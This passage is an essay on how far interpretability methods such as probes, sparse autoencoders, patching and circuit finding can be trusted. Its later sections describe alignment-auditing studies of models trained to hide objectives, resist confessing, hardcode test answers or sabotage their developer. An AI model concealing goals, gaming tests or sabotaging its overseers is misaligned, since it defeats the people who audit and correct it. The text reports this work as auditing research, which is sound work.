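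Behavioural tests can also share a bottleneck with internal ones. Activation patching measures a change in behaviour, so if the chosen score is misleading, a purely behavioural test that uses the same score will be misleading too. Language models also do much of the judging. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the first stage of training, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims were true, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the audits, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded them. A blind spot common to these models could affect several results at once, and comparing the mathematics of the methods would not reveal it. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed 97 per cent of the time with the program that graded mentions of testing, but they did not carefully study what biases the summaries had introduced.

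## What do control experiments say about agreement between these methods?

Biologists need samples that lack a structure to test whether their instruments show it anyway, but such samples are often hard to find. A researcher can make a language model that has learned nothing by setting its weights to random numbers, which takes a few seconds. If probes, autoencoders or circuit analyses find apparently meaningful features in that model too, finding similar features in a trained model is weak evidence that it learned them.

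### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights. Some of the random versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. In a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before.

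Another language model described 100 units from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in various texts, and the language model predicted from the description whether the marked tokens had activated the unit. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in the control.

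The control suggests that the apparent features in a random network come from the text and not from training. The network's activations still depend on which words are in the text, so a unit that responds to "Paris" can have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. The pattern in the activations is real, but whether such a unit is an artifact depends on the researcher's question, as it does for the sparkle of a kidney stone.

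A probe trained to detect the word "Paris" could well find much the same direction as that unit, even in a random network. If the two also match in a trained network, the match is good evidence that both methods read the activations correctly, but it does little to show that training produced the direction they found.

Other measurements did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones most units still responded to only one or a few tokens. They also cite two earlier studies that found clear differences. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess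 model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because its concepts already line up with rare words such as "serendipitous", whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### The dead salmon and the null test

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

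Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list similar results for probes, autoencoders and circuit analyses, all of which can yield plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend a null test. A researcher applies the same method to a trained network and to many random copies of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

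A small p means that random networks seldom do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an early language model, using probes for whether a film review is favourable. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test didn't distinguish the trained network from the random ones in any layer. This can happen because the researchers averaged the activations over each text, and even random vectors can record that a review contains the word "terrible". The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew in later layers and a comparison with 20 random networks is a rather weak test.

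Two other kinds of probe passed tests they could have failed. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT's middle layers than on random networks. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did better on the final layers of a small Pythia model than on random networks. The Pythia test was especially demanding because its random networks kept the trained model's word vectors, which already contain some geographic information.

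The rival explanation a control can rule out depends on what is randomised. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations are related to the property at all, while randomising the weights tests whether training made a difference. A researcher could also test agreement itself by measuring how closely a probe's direction matches the nearest autoencoder unit in a trained network and in 20 networks with random weights. If the match were just as close in the random networks, it would not be evidence of learning.

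### Why three good scores can certify nothing

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network real and made parts of the autoencoder random. They used the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and gave each autoencoder 73,728 units. Besides ordinary autoencoders, they trained three restricted kinds:

- In one, every unit's direction stayed at its random starting value, and only the encoder, which decides when a unit is active, could learn.
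- In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, while the directions and the thresholds for activity could learn.
- In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They then ran three tests that researchers often use as evidence that an autoencoder has found real features. The interpretability test measures how well a written description of a unit predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the one unit that best separates texts with a label from texts without it, and fits a probe to that unit alone. Causal editing copies the activity of selected units from one word to another. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris.

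The best restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

Agreement between tests is evidence for a hypothesis only if each test is less likely to succeed when the hypothesis is false. A researcher who saw only the trained autoencoder's results could not check this, and might think that three different tests had confirmed its features. Suppose an autoencoder with real features passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and one with random parts passes 87 per cent of the time. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. Even if the tests are conditionally independent, three passes have a combined ratio of only about 1.11, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 53. More tests of this kind would add little evidence.

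Some of the tests also share a weakness, in that a huge dictionary makes them easier to pass. Sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 units, and causal editing learns which units to copy. If each unit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of tracking a label by luck, and the units were independent, at least one would almost certainly do so. The many spots in the salmon's brain created the same problem.

The comparison is less damaging to autoencoders than the three pairs of scores suggest, because they come from different restricted versions. No single version did as well as the trained autoencoder on everything:

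| Autoencoder | Share of variance rebuilt | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the right fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get zero on the first part and full marks on the second, so it would score about 0.5. The autoencoder with random directions scored 0.55, only slightly better than no edit.

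The version that matched the trained autoencoder on editing was also not very random, because it could still learn a great deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with almost any other direction. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but even that minimum allows a cosine of about 0.3 with other directions.

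Across several layers, models and designs, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training usually helped, but a good score on its own is still poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

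They also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 units. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

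An autoencoder can do well on reconstruction while missing most features, as long as it captures the common ones. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity. The four designs had similar reconstruction scores even though they differed greatly in the features they found.

On artificial data in which every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features and the other three recovered almost none. So an autoencoder can find the true features under favourable conditions. But on real activations TopK had no such advantage over its restricted versions, so success on artificial data may not carry over.

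### The same data, a different random start

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so repeating it with new ones is an easy check. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from the model Llama-3-8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A feature that depends on the random starting numbers is at least partly an artifact of the analysis.

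Delisle and Tan found that in some models the most important units were less stable than units chosen at random, the opposite of what one would expect. They ranked units by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set a unit's activity to zero, and counted a unit as shared if another run contained one with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important units had no match in another run. Among 50 units chosen at random, the average was 19 to 27.

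They trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that can place over 99 per cent of the variance along one direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the autoencoder has to rebuild the vector (16, 0). One run might use a single unit with direction (1, 0) and an activity of 16. Another might use two units, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activity of 10:

10 × (0.8, 0.6) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (16, 0)

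Many other pairs would work equally well, so each run produces different ones. If a researcher then removes one unit of the pair, the 6 and the −6 no longer cancel, and the model receives a vector unlike any it normally computes. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only this sideways part of important units, which reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage caused by removing the whole units. The units had seemed important largely because removing them broke a cancellation that the autoencoder itself had created.

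When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 units that recurred in another run rose from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. In the two Gemma models they tested, where that direction was less dominant, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 recurred without the correction. Chance cannot explain so many matches, so something in the data must determine these directions.

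Stability still does not prove that the network uses the units. Delisle and Tan also raised the figure for GPT-2 from 6 to 95 per cent by adding a penalty on the sum of the units' activities. In the example above, one unit with an activity of 16 incurs a smaller penalty than two with a total of 20, so the penalty pushes every run towards similar solutions. The runs then agree partly because the researcher applied the same penalty to all of them.

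Runs can also agree at a coarser level than single units. According to Delisle and Tan, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual features often failed to recur, but the larger spaces they spanned mostly did. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports a similar result for the connections between features. Li trained pairs of autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of a Pythia model from six random starts. For each pair, an attribution graph records how the scores of the later units would respond to small changes in the earlier ones.

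Only a fifth of the units in one run corresponded to a single unit in another. But when Li wrote each unit as a combination of several units from the other run, the combinations reproduced 85 per cent of the graph, measured by its squared size. As a null test, they were compared with random combinations of the same sparsity, and they did better on every pair of runs.

The figure fell to 47 per cent when each graph kept only the units its own autoencoder had selected as active. Most of the drop came from units that had narrowly missed selection. Two published graphs could therefore look quite different even though the calculations behind them largely agreed.

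### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Repeated runs of an autoencoder share nearly everything except their starting values. Comparing autoencoder units with a probe is a more demanding test, because the probe also uses labels. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made this comparison in the model Gemma-2-9B, using a truth probe, which separates true from false statements. They told the model to answer deceptively and ranked 16,384 autoencoder units in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely each unit's direction matched the probe's. The second was by gradient, which measures how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" would change if the unit's activity changed slightly.

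Of the top 200 units in each ranking, 22 were the same. That is only 11 per cent, though chance would have produced about 2. The researchers then removed sets of 16 units and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Units removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest in direction to the probe | 6.1% |
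| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Chosen at random | 0.8% |

Removing units that ranked high on both lists had about twice the effect of removing units at the top of either one. This is modest evidence that agreement between the rankings is informative, because the removals were a separate check and could have shown that the units they agreed on did nothing. But both rankings use the same autoencoder, so neither could reveal a feature missing from its dictionary.

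The set of units with the largest effect came from the probe alone, without gradients. Tiwari and colleagues chose it by considering how active each unit was as well as its direction. A unit that lines up perfectly with the probe but is almost never active contributes little to the probe's score. The small overlap between the two rankings is therefore partly due to ranking units by direction alone, which is a crude way to decide what the probe reads. It does not show that probes and behaviour have little to do with each other. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model did use that direction in this case. The 16 units high in both rankings accounted for two-thirds of that effect.

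These results come from one layer of one model. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False", so removing the units shifted the model towards answering "False" rather than making it more honest.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why no amount of passive observation can show what a model uses. In one of their examples, two activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing that activation does not affect the output. More texts would not help, because the two activations would be equal in those too. Three probes and an autoencoder could all pick out the first activation and so agree completely.

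Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of models and autoencoders on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums. They removed single units and checked whether gradients and probes had correctly predicted the direction of the change in output. Gradients were right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where the output changed, and probes in only 17 to 35 per cent.

The figures for probes look worse than a coin toss partly because of how Guo and colleagues counted errors. Their probes read only the last token of the prompt. If a unit was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which they counted as wrong. The probes therefore often missed an effect without necessarily predicting the wrong direction. Probes that read more tokens avoid much of this problem, but Guo and colleagues found that they still overestimated the effects.

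### When an intervention misleads

Researchers turned to interventions partly because probes could not show what a network uses. But Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use, which can make an unused part look important. Conversely, removing an important part may change nothing, because other parts of the network can do the same job, so the part can look unimportant. Méloux and colleagues describe this second problem, which Thomas McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect.

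TopK autoencoders add another difficulty, because a small change in the network can produce large changes in their description of it. They keep a fixed number of units with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two units, and three units have scores of 5, 3.1 and 3.0. Their activities are then 5, 3.1 and 0. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the activities become 5, 0 and 3.0.

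Li found that zeroing one unit changed which units the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The usual attribution graph treats this selection as fixed. Li built another version that predicts the new scores and selects again. This reduced the typical error in the units' predicted activities from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

The graph that predicted unit activities more accurately was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li tested this on whether a verb agrees with its subject, by inserting each graph's predicted activities into the model. The more accurate graph had an average error of 0.285 in predicting how the model's preference would change, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for simply predicting no change. The jumps in activity were real changes in the autoencoder's description, but inside the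 model, changes in the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild largely cancelled them. A researcher who had used the unit activities to confirm the more accurate graph would have been misled about the model's behaviour.

In a more encouraging comparison, Guo and colleagues found that gradients and unit removal agreed on the direction of an effect in over 90 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the gradients capture how the model responds to these interventions, because the two methods could easily have disagreed. A gradient describes only very small changes, while removing a unit can be a large one. For small pushes along a unit's direction, the predicted and measured effects were almost identical, but for pushes five times as large as the unit's highest observed activity, most predictions were off by more than half.

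This agreement concerns the effect of changing a unit and doesn't establish what the unit represents. Both measurements use the same unit, prompts and chosen output, so they could agree perfectly even if the unit were mislabelled, as in the French recipes example.

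## Can a network of known structure play the part of the grid?

Hacking could check a microscope's picture of the grid against a drawing that people had made. Interpretability researchers usually have nothing like this to check against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares this to trying to invent a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Researchers have since built several kinds of network to serve as the familiar shape, though they know much more about the inside of some than of others.

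### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr is a compiler that translates code people can read into a transformer. It works out every weight from the code, so the transformer needs no training. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change each token separately, and others move information between tokens, as attention heads do.

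One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the tokens x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14 activations for each token. Twelve describe the input, including the token's identity and position. Another, called is_x, is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and the last holds the fraction. One layer calculates is_x, and a later attention head averages it over the tokens so far.

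Anyone who reads the program knows what a tool should find. A probe trained to tell whether a token is "x" will be perfectly accurate even before the network has calculated is_x, because one of the input activations already holds that information. Once the network has calculated is_x, two activations carry the same information and the probe could use either. But the attention head takes its values only from is_x, so changing the input activation at that point has no effect on the answer. Researchers can tell from the program whether the network uses what a probe reads, whereas in a language model they have to find out by experiment.

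Lindner and colleagues built the test objects but did not use them to compare tools. They report that Arthur Conmy and colleagues later used compiled networks to evaluate ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits.

Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. Each variable has its own activations, so a person can often see what the network is doing by looking at them, and a tool might succeed only because of this. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, training the compressed network to match the original's final output and its output at every layer. The network that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

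A network that sorts numbers was a harder case. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original recorded where each number should go by switching on one of several activations, so third place out of five would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed network seems to have used the size of a single number instead. A linear probe for "third place" works on the original encoding but not on the compressed one, because no single threshold separates 3 from both 2 and 4. Marking the probe against the original program would therefore count it as wrong for missing an encoding that the compressed network no longer used.

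### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with realistic weights and a known structure. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to follow compiled programs. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. For each network, the researchers chose which parts should carry out which steps, and then trained it to meet three requirements:

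- It gives the right output.
- If someone copies the value of a step from another input into the program, and copies the activations of the matching part into the network, both give the same output.
- Copying in the activations of a part outside the circuit does not change the output.

The last requirement was new, and a small example shows why it matters. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three parts:

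A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

Only A is supposed to be in the circuit. B and C cancel, so the network always gives the right answer, and swapping A has the same effect as in the program. But when x is 1, the network outputs 5, and replacing B with its value from a run where x is 4 changes the output to 8. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without the last requirement often had parts outside the circuit that affected the output.

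Gupta and colleagues trained their main 16 networks until they passed every such swap on inputs kept back from training. Replacing activations with their averages also gave the expected result, but replacing them with zeros did not, because parts outside the circuit then affected the output. They say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The training leaves both possibilities open. For example, a part that always outputs 7 passes every swap, since exchanging 7 for 7 does nothing, but setting it to 0 may change the answer. The tests therefore provide good evidence about which parts carry information that varies with the input, but weaker evidence that the other parts do nothing.

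They ran five automatic circuit-finding methods on these networks. ACDC, which replaces activations to test which connections matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of a network it can mask. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of replacements from gradients, did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several intermediate points did about as well as ACDC. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

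Some of ACDC's lead may come from how the researchers made the networks. The networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap. Small gradients would handicap methods that depend on them, and might not occur in an ordinary network.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later examined the same model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about biases in reward models.

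The teams were not told the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

Finding the invented documents is something like finding the pen-and-ink drawing, which is a good way to learn what is on the grid but a poor test of a microscope. Even the interpretability work drew on the documents, because the sparse autoencoder used in the audit had been trained on them. Four teams are also too few to establish how much access mattered. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

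AI systems have since attempted the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that a version of the model built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the objective. The documents described 52 biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but left five of the biases out of this training. The model came to exploit those five as well, and the researchers concluded that it had internalised the objective.

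The result is good evidence that something connects the habits. However, the documents also described the five omitted biases. A model that had only learned to match the documents' description of AI models would exploit those biases too, without aiming for a high reward.

The makers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. Among the 20 units most active at the start of the model's replies, they picked out one that responded when the model added needless decimal places, gave a country's population in brackets or recommended a film. It also responded to the invented documents. In the original Llama model, the same unit responded mainly to text about chemistry and technology, and to some text about machine learning.

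Sheshadri and colleagues take this to mean that the model had learned an internal link between the habits. It may have, but the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers chose the unit because it looked interesting. They had put the habits into the model but not the unit, so they had no known design to compare the unit with.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. It has 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one had stronger training against confessing. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right.

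The investigator could always chat with the model. The researchers gave it one additional tool at a time:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| The model finishes many answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
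| Activations shifted in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a varied set of prompts written by another language model. Without these prompts, the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use activations helped the investigator most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the tools made it slightly less successful. In one of the best cases, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator identify a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it had the model continue plain text.

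A low score does not always mean that the tool missed the behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder's units pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Hacking's untrained philosopher at the microscope would have had the same difficulty. The honesty tool had a worse fault. It often made models confess to misbehaviour they had not been trained to show, and the investigator wasted time on these artifacts of the intervention.

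AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms, since every model has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included harmless models. A human auditor, helped by an automated one, had two hours to sort three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two that were not, and got all five right. The harmless models served as controls, as platelets without granules do for biologists. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the auditor caught them by examining their behaviour, so the result does not test any tool for reading activations.

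### Who checked the made network?

Van Fraassen objected that people need a microscope to know whether the grid shrank correctly. This objection does not apply to a compiled network, because its structure follows from its program. The compiler could contain a mistake, but a patient person could check a network with 14 activations by hand. In this respect a compiled network is a better test object than Hacking's grid.

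The charge of circularity applies in part to InterpBench. Training, not a compiler, produces the final weights, and the makers confirm the structure by swapping activations. ACDC also works by replacing activations. If such replacements always missed some kind of structure, the makers would leave it out of the reference circuit, ACDC would fail to find it, and ACDC would still get a perfect score. But the makers decided in advance which parts should do which jobs, without using ACDC. The circularity therefore mostly affects the claim that nothing else in the network matters.

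A similar problem affects Gupta and colleagues' evidence that their networks are realistic. They ran ACDC on compiled networks, on their own, and on networks trained in the ordinary way. Their networks' results were closer to those of the ordinary networks than the compiled networks' results were. But networks with similar ACDC results can still differ in ways ACDC cannot detect. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in one example by comparing weights, and again their network resembled the ordinary one more closely than the compiled one did.

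With a hidden objective, whether the test is circular depends on what the researcher wants to know. The model's makers can establish how it behaves without any interpretability tool, so testing whether a tool helps someone discover that behaviour is not circular. But the argument would be circular, in just the way van Fraassen described, if a researcher cited an autoencoder unit as proof that the objective is represented inside the model and then credited the autoencoder with having found it.

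### Networks that nobody designed

Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers design the training process, not the resulting abilities. A network may therefore use a method that no programmer would have thought of. People can do modular addition by simple carrying, but a small transformer trained on this task used a Fourier transform, and researchers understood its method only afterwards. A tool could recognise every program in a library of human-written programs and still miss a method like this.

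Researchers can also tune a tool until it gives the answer they already know. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 units active, but only 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. In a language model, researchers have no list of known features to help them choose that number.

AuditBench gives the most direct evidence about whether success carries over, and it is discouraging. Its groups of models had the same original model and the same planted behaviours, and differed only in training method. Yet average success across the tools fell from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. If results change this much between two ways of planting the same behaviour, they may change at least as much for a behaviour that nobody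 planted. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such narrow training leaves readable traces in the activations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose more diffusely.

Failure on a known network may not carry over to real ones either. Gupta and colleagues think a method that cannot find the right circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results in large ones. This is a sensible starting assumption, but the small gradients are a reason for caution. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar", but warn that some methods might depend on properties that only real networks have. A researcher should find out why a method failed before rejecting it.

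Shrinking Hacking's grid was supposed to change only its size, so its makers could reduce it to the scale of a cell and still know its layout. None of these networks has that advantage. Making a network more realistic usually changes what its makers were sure of, as compression did with the sorting program. At the far end, a 70-billion-weight model with a planted objective is realistic in most respects, but its makers know almost nothing about how it stores that objective.

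Hacking also drew a more limited conclusion from the grid than interpretability researchers might draw from their networks. In *Microscopes* he uses it to answer someone who doubts that microscopes ever show things as they are. He does not argue that dense bodies must be real because microscopes show the grid correctly. Similarly, researchers can use a compiled network to show that probes or patching sometimes find real structure, and to expose the faults of these methods, but not to establish that a particular feature reported in Claude is real.

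The grid was also in the same picture as the platelet. The nearest equivalent would be a part of known structure inside a trained network, and Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting their compiler to make one. A researcher who thinks she understands part of a network could write her account as a program, compile it, and substitute the result for the original part. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already done something similar by hand. They replaced some components of a network trained on modular addition with their own idealised versions, and found that this could even improve its performance. Such a test applies directly to a network that nobody designed, so it doesn't depend on success with a designed network carrying over. It shows that the replacement does the same job, though the original may have done it in a different way.
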